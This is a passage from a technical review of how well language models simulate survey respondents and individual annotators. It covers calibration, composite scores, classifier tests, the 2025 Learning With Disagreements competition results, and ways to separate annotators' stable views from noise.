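Wrong answer rates and wrong combinations of answers both affect the coverage gap, and the models' rates were poor. Their average Jensen–Shannon distance from the human rates on the World Values Survey was 0.31 to 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the independent sampler. To separate the two problems, Kumagae and Kaneko changed just enough simulated answers to match the human rates on each question in each group. Suppose half of the simulated respondents choose 1 and half choose 2 on a three-point question, while a quarter of human respondents choose 1, a quarter choose 2 and half choose 3. The procedure changes half of the 1s to 2s and all of the original 2s to 3s.

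After calibration, every model did better than the independent sampler. We can score each generator by how much of the gap it closes between the independent sampler (0%) and a second human sample (100%).

| | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated language models | 5–20% | 7–29% |
| Two latent classes | 34% | 43% |
| Gaussian copula | 75% | 64% |

The models' answers to different questions are correlated in a partly human way, but they capture less of the joint pattern than a population with only two kinds of people does. These percentages probably understate what the models had learned, because the calibration picks which answers to change at random. If a model gives everyone the same answer to a question, its calibrated answers to that question are no different from independent draws. A method that took a respondent's other answers into account might preserve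 more of the joint pattern.

The baselines had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the test respondents, but fitting them to other people from the same groups doesn't change the main result. On the World Values Survey, Gemma, the best language model, scored 1.186 in this comparison, worse than the independent sampler at 1.165 and the copula at 1.088. On the election survey, Llama's 1.273 was almost the same as the independent sampler's 1.272, but the copula was much better at 1.109. These baselines still need 100 real answers from each group, while the language models need none, so the copula is useful for measuring what the models lack but can't replace them for a group that nobody has surveyed.

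Including all of a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt, instead of at most three, narrowed the coverage gap in all twelve combinations of model and survey. Gemma's gap on the World Values Survey fell from 1.205 to 1.113 in a test on 41 of the groups, and Llama's on the election survey fell from 1.274 to 1.156 in a test on 37. These were the only two results clearly better than the independent sampler, and neither matched the copula. The longer history also raised the off-support ratio in eleven of the twelve cases. GPT-5.4-nano's rose from 1.189 to 1.304 on the election survey, so the model covered real people better but some of its simulated respondents became less like them, perhaps because its earlier mistakes influenced its later answers.

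More capable models contracted more. On the World Values Survey, GPT-5.4 had a smaller coverage gap than GPT-5.4-nano (1.199 against 1.270) but also a lower off-support ratio (0.692 against 0.990). Gemini-3.1-pro also had an off-support ratio of 0.692, and its coverage gap was slightly worse than that of the much cheaper flash-lite. More reasoning before each answer had a similar effect. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, altered the coverage gap by at most 0.033.

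Larger panels improve the score of any generator, because a person's nearest neighbour is closer when there are more neighbours to choose from.

| World Values Survey: RCG by simulated respondents per group | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.271 | 1.193 | 1.130 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.204 | 1.141 | 1.094 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.267 | 1.189 | 1.124 |
| Independent sampler | 1.161 | 1.074 | 1.003 |
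| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 0.931 | 0.847 |

Kumagae and Kaneko estimate by extrapolation that the three language models would need at least 500,000 respondents per group to reach a ratio of 1. The independent sampler needs only about 10,000, and its off-support ratio at that size is 0.993. It then looks human by both measures, even though its respondents' answers are unrelated within each group. These ratios are therefore weak evidence of human-like answers unless the human and simulated panels are the same size and the independent sampler fails the same test.

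Missing answers also affect the comparison, because people skip questions and models rarely do. Distances based on fewer questions vary more, which makes the nearest human neighbour look closer. Deleting simulated answers to match the pattern of questions people skipped lowered the models' coverage gaps by at most 0.014 on the World Values Survey and by 0.03 to 0.05 on the election survey, where people had skipped 6% of questions. Most annotation datasets are missing far more than 6% of their labels, so this correction would be essential there.

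### A composite score for 37 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested many more models on their smaller survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. Its 68 questions were mostly about change in the organisation, engagement at work and performance. Each of 37 models received the profiles of 100 of these people, including age, education, job and tenure, and answered the whole questionnaire for each person in one prompt.

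The composite score combines five components:

$$0.25\,D+0.25\,C+0.20\,R+0.20\,M+0.10\,G.$$

$D$ measures how close the answer rates are, and $C$ is the matrix correlation. $R$ compares Cronbach's alpha on one scale, and $G$ compares differences between groups, such as managers and other staff.

$M$ measures how closely the simulation reproduces a mediation effect, in which one variable is related to another through a third. Employees who liked change were more engaged in their work, and engaged employees rated their own performance higher. The standardised coefficients for these two steps were 0.42 and 0.39, and their product, 0.16, is the indirect effect. $M$ is 1 if the simulated indirect effect is also 0.16 and falls to 0 if it is off by 0.5 or more.

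| | Total | Answer rates | Correlations | Alpha | Mediation | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.886 | 0.996 | 0.923 | 0.990 | 0.707 | 0.672 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 | 0.824 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.970 | 0.722 | 0.382 |
| MiniMax-M3, the best model | 0.814 | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.520 |
| Independent sampler | 0.444 | 0.997 | 0.011 | 0.097 | 0.667 | 0.395 |

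The best language model scored almost as high as a copula that used no information about the 100 people. It was far behind the copula on answer rates and somewhat behind on correlations, but it made up most of the difference on mediation, where it scored higher than the people's real answers. Because 100 people are a small sample, their indirect effect differed from that of all 263 employees by about 0.15, which gave their real answers a mediation score of 0.707. A perfect simulator of the 100 people would also score 0.707, so the model's higher score doesn't show that it simulates them any better. The excess added 0.058 to its total, which would otherwise have been 0.756.

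The mediation component also gives fairly high scores to models that produce no mediation. An indirect effect of zero is only 0.16 from the human value, so it still scores 0.68. This is why the independent sampler did almost as well on mediation as the real employees.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė set the weights before running any model, so they could not have chosen them to favor a particular result. But other, equally defensible weights change the winner. The real people's totals in the second and third rows of this table can be calculated from their component scores.

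| Weights | Best language model | Copula fitted to others | Same 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.886 |
| All components equal | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.858 |
| Correlations and alpha only | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.957 |
| More on mediation and group differences | 0.796 | 0.704 | 0.804 |

With the last set of weights, the best model comes close to the real answers. The ranking of the 37 models also changes, and its correlation with the planned ranking is only 0.50 when the score uses just the correlations and alpha. A composite can be convenient for a first comparison, but it lets a good score on one property make up for a bad score on another, so the component scores are more useful to someone who needs a particular property.

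### Classifiers that separate simulated rows from human ones

Researchers can train a classifier to tell human answer profiles from simulated ones, which avoids having to choose a distance or a set of weights. They mix complete profiles from both sources, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen simulated profile as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

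Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and averaged their AUCs. The median over the 37 language models was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97. MiniMax-M3 got 0.98, so its respondents were still easy to recognise despite its high composite score. The independent sampler got 0.68, a multivariate normal baseline 0.52 and the Gaussian copula 0.39.

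The value fell below 0.5 because the classifier learned a difference in the training rows that was reversed in the test rows. This can happen when two samples have almost identical averages, because a surplus in one part of the data must then be balanced by a deficit in the rest. A value below 0.5 is therefore not evidence that the copula's respondents are more realistic than a value of 0.5 would indicate. The copula also had an advantage in this test, because this version was fitted to all 263 employees.

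The independent sampler was much harder to detect than MiniMax-M3, although its composite score was only about half as high and its answers had none of the joint pattern in human answers. A classifier can use any difference between human and simulated profiles, and some of the easiest differences to detect have little to do with how labels go together. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of flagging each comment and a model has a 60% chance, with all labels independent. The best possible AUC is 0.55 on one comment, but the small errors add up, so it rises to about 0.88 with 68 comments and 0.996 with 350. Many uses could tolerate an error of ten percentage points in each label rate, even though a classifier could detect it almost perfectly with enough comments.

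In the employee survey, simulated answers differed from real ones in several ways that a classifier could use to tell them apart. The models avoided the ends of the scales and chose the midpoint too often. A simulated employee's answers also varied less across questions than a real employee's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points against 1.19. When GPT-5.4-mini simulated 28 employees answering the item "I don't like changes" 20 times each, it answered 2 in 552 of the 560 cases. Most models also relied too heavily on one detail in the profile, how relevant the person considered the changes at work. The correlation between this perceived relevance and disliking change was −0.14 among real employees but averaged −0.72 in the models.

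To find out which kind of difference distinguishes the simulated panel from the human one, researchers could shuffle each item's labels separately within each panel and retrain the classifier. If the AUC hardly falls, the label rates alone are enough to separate the panels. Researchers could also calibrate the label rates first and measure how well the classifier still separates the panels. Both tests need a human baseline from a classifier trained to separate two samples of people.

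The type of classifier also matters, because a logistic regression that uses each item separately can't detect a wrong joint pattern if all the average answers are right. If the logistic regression was at chance on the independent sampler, the random forest must have had an AUC of about 0.86, since the two averaged 0.68. Passing a test with a weak classifier, or with very few rows to learn from, is therefore weak evidence that simulated annotators have human answer profiles.

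### Errors in later analyses

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether simulated data would lead to wrong conclusions about mediation. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance was positive in 36 of the 37 models, as it is in people, but the median was 0.42, whereas the effect in people was 0.16. A researcher who used such data to plan a study would greatly overestimate the effect and might recruit too few people to detect it.

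For seven other indirect paths, the human effect was small and not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the combined data from all models, four of these paths had significant effects larger than 0.10. Individual models produced such effects on between zero and six of the seven paths, with a median of two.

| Indirect path | Human effect | All models combined | Models with the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
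| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → absorption in work | 0.092 | 0.218 | 20 of 37 |
| Task performance → behaviour towards change → counterproductive behaviour | −0.017 | −0.111 | 14 of 37 |
| Dedication to work → behaviour towards change → task performance | 0.040 | 0.126 | 10 of 37 |
| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → task performance | 0.049 | 0.228 | 4 of 37 |

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call these effects fabricated. That is probably too strong for the first path, because 263 people are too few to rule out a real effect of about 0.09, and the models may only have exaggerated it. Only four models had the last path's effect in their own data, but it was the largest of the seven in the combined data. Combining the models increases the sample to 3,673 rows, which makes weak effects easier to detect. It also mixes models that may have different average answers,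 and those differences can make variables correlate. The results for individual models are better evidence, and they still show that a typical model would lead a researcher to about two false findings in seven attempts.

We would expect such errors if simulated people are too consistent. The questionnaires divide attitudes, engagement and performance into subscales that should measure different things. Among the employees, 4 of 12 pairs of subscales were too closely related to count as distinct by a common criterion. In the simulated data, an average of two thirds of the pairs were too closely related. When all the variables correlate with each other, almost any variable will appear to affect another indirectly through a third.

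In the last test, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to each model's simulated data that predicted performance from attitudes and engagement, then used it to predict the performance of 30% of the real employees. A regression fitted to the other 70% explained 28% of the variance in performance. The regressions fitted to simulated data had an average $R^2$ of −0.14, so on average they did worse than predicting the mean for everyone. $R^2$ was negative for 20 of the 37 models, including MiniMax-M3 (−0.24), and only four did as well as the regression fitted to human data. Across all models, $R^2$ correlated at only 0.21 with the composite score.

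A negative $R^2$ can result from a wrong joint pattern or a wrong average. If a model understates everyone's performance by the same amount, its regression may rank employees correctly and still predict badly. Correcting the average before the test would distinguish these causes. A similar test for annotators could use the simulated labels to fit a rule that predicts how people label jokes from how they label swearing, then apply that rule to real annotators who had labelled both.

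## Scoring predictions for named annotators

A linked prediction, such as whether Ada will flag a certain comment, depends on who is labelling. An ordinary text classifier receives only the comment, so it predicts the same label for every annotator. An annotator model also needs information about the annotator.

### How annotator models represent a person

In the separate-head networks of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, the shared network turns a comment $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and the head of annotator $k$ turns those numbers into label probabilities:

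$$P(y\mid x,k)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_k\,h(x)+b_k\big).$$

The parameters $W_k$ and $b_k$ belong to that annotator alone. During training, Ada's labels change her head and the shared network, but not Cem's head.

Each annotator's head needs many labels from that annotator. If $h(x)$ contains 768 numbers, as in RoBERTa-base, a linear head for a yes/no label has 1,538 parameters. The annotators in the Gab data had labelled about 4,800 posts each. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, used datasets with thousands of annotators, many of whom had about 20 training labels or fewer. On these datasets, separate heads did better than a model trained on majority labels but worse than every model that used demographic information.

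A learned embedding takes fewer parameters per person, because one network $f$ combines each annotator's embedding $e_k$ with the text:

$$P(y\mid x,k)=f\big(h(x),e_k\big).$$

If Ada and Ben give similar labels, training tends to move their embeddings closer together, so Ada's labels help predict Ben's. Some systems get a similar effect by adding the annotator's identifier to the text as a token.

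The newest approach puts an annotator's past labels into a language model's prompt as examples. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten examples per annotator and asked it to predict that person's label on a new item. They compared choosing examples by similarity to the new item with choosing them by how often the annotator used each label, and found only small differences.

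Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, trained a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, first on more than 40 other datasets and then on the competition's data. Within each competition training prompt, all the labels came from one annotator, so the model learned to infer a person's habits from earlier examples. For each prediction, they filled the prompt with as many of the annotator's past labels as would fit, on average about 16 for irony and 29 to 35 for the other tasks. They then read the model's probability for every possible label.

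### The error measures

In the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, the score for individual yes/no labels was the error rate. If $a_i$ annotators labelled item $i$, with true labels $t_{ik}$ and predicted labels $p_{ik}$, it is

$$\mathrm{ER}(i)=\frac{1}{a_i}\sum_{k=1}^{a_i}|t_{ik}-p_{ik}|,$$

the share of those annotators whose label the system got wrong. For rating scales, the organisers divided each error by the range of the scale, $s$:

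$$\mathrm{NAD}(i)=\frac{1}{a_i}\sum_{k=1}^{a_i}\frac{|t_{ik}-p_{ik}|}{s}.$$

The range is 5 for the sarcasm scale from 1 to 6, and 10 for the paraphrase scale from −5 to 5. The four people who rated the curt "hi" for sarcasm chose 1, 3, 1 and 2. A system that predicts 1 for all of them is off by 0, 2, 0 and 1 points, an average of 0.75, so its normalised distance is 0.75/5 = 0.15. Leonardelli and colleagues also multiply by 100 in their printed formula, but not in their results.

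The final score is an average over items rather than over labels or annotators. An irony item can have between 2 and 21 annotators, so one person's label can count about ten times as much on one item as on another.

### Results of the 2025 competition

The table shows the three leading systems and a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label or, in the task on label rates, the most frequent distribution. Lower scores are better throughout.

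| | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual labels** | | | | |
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| **Label rates** | | | | |
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.746 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.792 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
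| twinhter | 0.447 | 0.835 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent distribution | 0.518 | 1.170 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

Opt-ICL won both tasks overall. On irony, though, it got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, against 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team beat the baseline significantly. Most teams beat the baseline on label rates. The team twinhter, which trained a BERT model on pairs of a text and an annotator, beat the baseline by 0.071 on label rates but did slightly worse than it on individual labels.

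Another team, PromotionGo, entered only the irony task on label rates and scored 0.428, a statistical tie with Opt-ICL. Its model had no information about the annotators, so a model could match the best available predictions of label rates on this dataset without knowing who gave each label.

The tasks differ partly because the error rate changes only when a prediction crosses 50%. Suppose a model's estimate of the chance that an annotator finds a reply ironic rises from 20% to the correct 45%. The predicted label rate improves, but the predicted label is still "not ironic".

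The paraphrase result looks much stronger, but the baseline was poor. A distance of 0.080 corresponds to 0.8 points on the scale, compared with 3.6 points for the baseline, which was hardly better than random labels (0.367). The baseline predicted the most frequent label, but the constant that minimises absolute distance is the median, and each annotator's own median would be harder still to beat. The systems also had 400 training labels from each of only four annotators, and the three leading systems used the annotators' written explanations as well. With 50 test items, small differences between systems mean little.

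All three leading systems derived their label rates from their predictions for individuals. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding annotators improves prediction in general. That may be true, but the method also has an advantage in this task because the target is the distribution among the few people who labelled the item. If five strict annotators happened to label a comment, a system given their identities can predict a higher rate. Knowing who labelled an item is less useful for estimating what share of a whole population would object.

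### Past labels and demographics

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system one at a time to see which ones mattered for individual labels.

| | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Only one past label in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No training on the competition data | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |

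Reducing the past labels to one made predictions worse on every dataset, while leaving out the demographics made a significant difference only on irony, where the effect was small. But even with past labels, when the system wasn't trained on the competition data, its error on irony was the same as the baseline's.

The competition was a limited test of demographics, since for sarcasm the systems had only age and gender, with some values missing. Zhang and Çöltekin had seven attributes per annotator for hate speech and eight for toxicity, including education and political ideology. They measured F1, which combines the share of the model's flags that are correct with the share it finds of the comments it should flag. Their best demographic model scored 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for separate heads.

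They didn't compare demographics with annotator embeddings or past labels in a prompt, so the result doesn't show that demographics work better. A combination of seven attributes may also be rare enough to identify an annotator, and nearly every annotator in the hate speech test set was in the training set. In the toxicity data, about a third of the test annotators seem to have been new. A separate head for each annotator can't have learned anything about the new ones, which probably explains some of the difference there.

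In the competition, every test annotator had appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore don't show how well the systems would do on new people. A system that takes past labels as input could in principle handle a new annotator who supplies a few, whereas a system with a separate head or embedding for each annotator would first have to fit a new one. To test this, researchers would have to keep some annotators out of training and then give the system only a few of their labels.

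### Why accurate labels can give wrong label rates

Always predicting each annotator's more likely label can give the wrong label rate, as with the joke that each annotator had a 30% chance of flagging. Drawing each label at random with the correct probability gives the right rate on average but is less accurate. If every annotator says yes to a comment with probability 0.6, always predicting yes is right 60% of the time but gives a yes rate of 100%. Random draws give an average yes rate of 60% but match the annotator's label only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time.

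The same trade-off arises when annotators differ and the model has each one's exact probability of saying yes. Suppose half the annotators say yes to each of two comments with probability 0.9, the other half do so with probability 0.3, and each person's two answers are independent.

| | Individual labels correct | Label rate | Correlation between the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | | 60% | 0.375 |
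| Each annotator's most likely label | 80% | 50% | 1 |
| Random draw from each annotator's probabilities | 70% | 60% | 0.375 |
| Yes for everyone | 60% | 100% | undefined |

The system with the most accurate labels gets the label rate wrong and makes the labels on the two comments perfectly correlated. Random draws reproduce both the label rate and the correlation, but they are ten percentage points less accurate. A leaderboard based on individual errors would therefore rank the two in the wrong order for anyone who needs a realistic population of annotators.

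Sorensen and Choi dealt with this by submitting different answers to the two tasks. To predict an individual annotator's answer, they chose the most likely yes/no label or, for ratings, the median of the predicted distribution, which minimises the expected distance. To predict label rates on irony and paraphrases, they averaged the annotators' probabilities. On the other two datasets, they mixed these averages equally with the single answers, which had worked better on development data. The mix may have worked better because measuring distance from a small group's labels can reward a system for predicting too little disagreement, as with the samples of five annotators discussed earlier.

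Ignatev and colleagues always took GPT-4o's most likely answer and counted the answers to get label rates. On irony, their system was better than twinhter at individual labels (0.300 against 0.319, where lower is better) but worse at label rates (0.469 against 0.447). They noticed that their models often predicted unanimity on items that looked straightforward but had divided annotators. In one such item, a post about what old Indian coins used to buy gets the reply "How old are you?", which more than half of the annotators found ironic.

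Competition organisers could avoid the conflict by asking for the probability that each annotator says yes and scoring its squared difference from the actual label. In the example where each annotator says yes with probability 0.6, a system that predicts 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, while one that predicts 1 has 0.40. Exaggerating the probability would therefore worsen a system's expected score.

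### Tests on discourse relations and sexism

Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, compared soft-label and annotator models on a task where people disagree mainly because it is hard. Crowd workers read two sentences and chose a connective to fit between them, which shows how they think the sentences relate. Each pair received ten labels, and the 164 workers gave about 450 each. Yung and colleagues grouped the relations into 5 or 17 classes. The last two columns show the Manhattan distance from the human label rates.

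| | Individual accuracy, 5 classes | Individual accuracy, 17 classes | Distance, 5 classes | Distance, 17 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.570 | 1.126 |
| Soft labels | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.547 | 0.878 |
| Annotator embeddings | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.367 | 1.187 |
| Separate heads | 0.34 | 0.10 | | |

With 17 classes, the soft-label model predicted label rates best, and the embedding model predicted individual labels best. The embedding model's label rates were worse than those of a network trained only on majority labels. Separate heads failed, perhaps because there was too little data to train the roughly 13,000 parameters in a linear head for 17 classes.

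With 5 classes, the embedding model did better on both counts by Manhattan distance, but the soft-label model had slightly better label rates by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.118 against 0.123). *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) compared five annotator models on the four competition datasets and also found that the ranking changed with the metric. No model was consistently best across the datasets on any single metric. Anyone claiming that one architecture models annotators better therefore needs to name the metric.

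*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) found that showing language models examples of an annotator's labels did not consistently improve predictions of how that annotator would judge sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. The study collected 6,731 comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and the same three native speakers of each dialect labelled all of its comments. The models received eight of an annotator's labels and predicted that person's judgement of a new comment. These predictions were compared with those from an ordinary prompt, whose single answer was used for all three annotators.

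For four models built for Arabic, the individual prompts increased the error in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dialect. GPT-5.6 Terra's error fell on the Saudi and Egyptian comments but rose from 0.206 to 0.237 on the Moroccan ones. The Moroccan annotators differed most from one another, with the strictest calling 55% of comments sexist and the most lenient 33%, so distinguishing between them should have helped the most. Eight examples may be too few to show how readily an annotator calls a comment sexist.

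Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained networks with separate heads. The heads' predictions differed on 21–33% of the test comments, not far below the 25–34% on which people disagreed, but these were often not the same comments. Marking every comment as contested would have achieved a higher F1 score for identifying the contested ones.

Agreement with one annotator can also be misleading. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra matched two of the Moroccan annotators on 83–85% of comments and the third on only 73%, although it had no information about any of them. It called comments sexist too often, so it agreed more with the two annotators who used that label more.

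### Annotators who disagree with the others

Prediction error can vary widely between people, and an average can hide this. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined these differences with 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The algorithms included separate heads and methods from recommender systems, but no prompted language models, which were too expensive and hadn't done better in early trials.

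They gave each annotator a disagreement score, the average share of other annotators who chose a different label for the same text. They then fitted the regression

$$Y_{mda}=\alpha_{md}+\beta_D Z^{D}_{da}+\beta_S Z^{S}_{da}+\gamma Z^{C}_{da}+\varepsilon_{mda},$$

where $Y_{mda}$ is the squared error of algorithm $m$ on annotator $a$ in dataset $d$, divided by the squared range of the scale. The constant $\alpha_{md}$ absorbs how well the algorithm does on the dataset in general. $Z^{D}$ is the annotator's disagreement score, $Z^{S}$ the share of texts that the annotator didn't label and $Z^{C}$ the logarithm of the number of test labels (plus one), all in standard deviations.

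The coefficient for disagreement was 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.033. On a scale from 1 to 5, this means that an annotator whose disagreement is one standard deviation above average would have a mean squared error 0.4 higher. Yung and colleagues found a similar pattern with 17 classes. Their embedding model was right 25% of the time for workers with low agreement and 44% of the time for those with high agreement.

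Unusual annotators may still be predictable. Someone who always chose the opposite of the majority's yes/no label would have a very high disagreement score, yet a suitable model could predict their labels perfectly. Clicking at random would also produce a lot of disagreement, but no model could predict those labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues can't tell how many annotators of each kind their data contain, so models may be predicting people with unpopular opinions poorly, or the labels may be noisier.

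The coefficient for missing labels was 0.001 and not significant, so people who had labelled less weren't clearly harder to predict. This may not conflict with Sorensen and Choi's experiment, in which cutting an annotator's past labels to one increased the error. Sorensen and Choi removed labels from the same people, while Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people who had chosen, or received, different amounts of work. Lowmanstone and colleagues' algorithms can also learn a lot about one annotator from the others.

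### Whether one annotator's predicted labels fit together

Even if a system has a low error rate and the right label rates, its predictions for one person may not be correlated across items the way that person's labels are. Suppose eight annotators judge two nearly identical jokes, and each gives both jokes the same label. Two hypothetical models, V and W, predict each annotator's labels.

| Annotator | Human labels | Model V | Model W |
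|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 | 0 0 | 0 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 1 | 1 1 | 1 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 0 |
| 6 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 1 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 |
| Error rate on each joke | | 25% | 25% |
| Label rate of each joke | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation between the jokes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model V gets both jokes wrong for two people, but each of its simulated annotators gives the two jokes the same label. In Model W, half of the simulated annotators give the two jokes different labels, and the labels for one joke are unrelated to those for the other. The competition would score both models the same because it compares predictions with labels one item at a time.

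As with separate queries to a persona, correct probabilities for each item aren't enough to simulate an annotator across items. If Ada has a 50% chance of flagging each of two jokes but always gives both the same label, drawing her labels separately will produce different labels for the two jokes half the time.

Ignatev and colleagues looked at some annotators across items. In the paraphrase data, one annotator used the rating 0 much more often than the others, mostly for questions that were unrelated but not contradictory. Their models tended to reproduce this pattern and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it. This is evidence that past labels can convey how a person uses a scale, but it doesn't show that the models assign 0 to the right combinations of items.

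Annotator models can also help test simulated annotators. If people differ in lasting ways, knowing who the annotator is should help predict their labels. Sarumi and colleagues checked this in their study of annotator personas, using the Brexit tweets with six annotators. Adding a token that identified the annotator raised F1 from 68.6 to 77.6 on the human labels, but lowered it from 72.2 to 69.4 on labels that the language model Llama 2 had produced with six individual personas. The personas' labels agreed with one another much more than the people's did, so identifying the annotator could add little. Even a large gain wouldn't show that the labels on particular items are correlated, because an identifier can also help when one annotator says yes more often than another.

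Comparing correlations between items would test that, but it requires several predictions for the same annotator, preferably drawn jointly. The paraphrase data have 50 test labels per annotator but only four annotators. The sarcasm data have 860 annotators, with fewer than four test labels each.

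## Separating stable differences between annotators from item averages and random answers

A system can predict Ada's labels fairly well just by predicting the average label for each comment. Where it gets her wrong, it may have missed a lasting opinion of hers, or she may have clicked at random, which no system could predict. To distinguish these cases, researchers split each answer into four parts:

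$$y_{kit}=\mu_i+\theta_k+\gamma_{ki}+\varepsilon_{kit}.$$

Here $y_{kit}$ is the rating that annotator $k$ gives item $i$ on occasion $t$. The item mean $\mu_i$ is the average rating of item $i$ across all annotators. The general tendency $\theta_k$ is how far annotator $k$'s ratings usually fall above or below the item means. The stable view $\gamma_{ki}$ is how far the annotator's opinion of item $i$ consistently differs from the sum of the item mean and the general tendency. The noise $\varepsilon_{kit}$ changes from one occasion to the next.

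Suppose four annotators rate the toxicity of two comments from 0 to 10. The first comment swears at a referee, and the second is a joke about vicars. Each pair of numbers gives the values for the two comments in that order.

| | First ratings | Deviation from item mean | Average deviation | Remainder | Second ratings, case 1 | Second ratings, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8, 2 | +3, −1 | +1 | +2, −2 | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
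| Ben | 6, 0 | +1, −3 | −1 | +2, −2 | 6, 0 | 2, 4 |
| Cem | 4, 6 | −1, +3 | +1 | −2, +2 | 4, 6 | 8, 2 |
| Dora | 2, 4 | −3, +1 | −1 | −2, +2 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Item mean | 5, 3 | | | | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |

Ada is slightly strict overall, by one point. She also rated the swearing two points higher and the joke two points lower than her strictness would predict. We can't tell from her first ratings whether these remainders are her settled opinion or an accident. In case 1, everyone gives the same ratings in the second round, so the remainders are stable views. In case 2, Ben and Cem rate both comments differently the second time, and the remainders in the two rounds are uncorrelated across the four people. The remainders in case 2 were therefore noise, although the general tendencies are still there.

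If the noise on the two occasions is independent, the correlation between first and second deviations equals the stable share of their variance:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_\theta+\sigma^2_\gamma}{\sigma^2_\theta+\sigma^2_\gamma+\sigma^2_\varepsilon}.$$

The average squared deviation in the first ratings is 5, of which the general tendencies account for 1 and the remainders for 4. The correlation is therefore 1 in case 1 and 0.2 in case 2. Real annotators will be somewhere in between. The estimate of the stable share is too high if people remember and copy their first answers. Real changes of mind, however, count as noise.

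### Predicting deviations from the item mean

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, applied this split to four public datasets of people who took surveys or experiments. They first subtracted the human item mean $\bar y_i$ from both the human answers and the model's predictions $\hat y_{ki}$, then correlated what was left over all pairs of a person and an item. The square of this correlation is the de-meaned $R^2$:

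$$R^2_{\text{dm}}=\operatorname{Corr}^2\big(y_{ki}-\bar y_i,\;\hat y_{ki}-\bar y_i\big).$$

Perfect predictions score 1. Because it is a correlation, predictions with the right pattern but too little spread can score 1 as well.

They also computed an item-mean baseline, which predicts each person's answer with the average of other people's answers to the same item. It uses no information about the person.

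In Twin-2K-500, about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions. The dataset's creators used the answers to build digital twins, language models prompted with one person's earlier answers to predict that person's new ones. For the second dataset, which Ahn and colleagues call the Megastudy, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The third dataset is the 2016 American election survey with the GPT-3 predictions that Argyle and colleagues released. The fourth, SocSci210, contains 210 social science experiments. Its developers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 170 of the experiments to make Socrates, and the table shows Socrates's results on the other 40.

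| | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | De-meaned $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition differs between datasets, so figures are comparable only within the same row. The baseline was more accurate than the model on all four datasets. Using medians instead of means would probably have improved the baseline further, because most of these scores use absolute errors.

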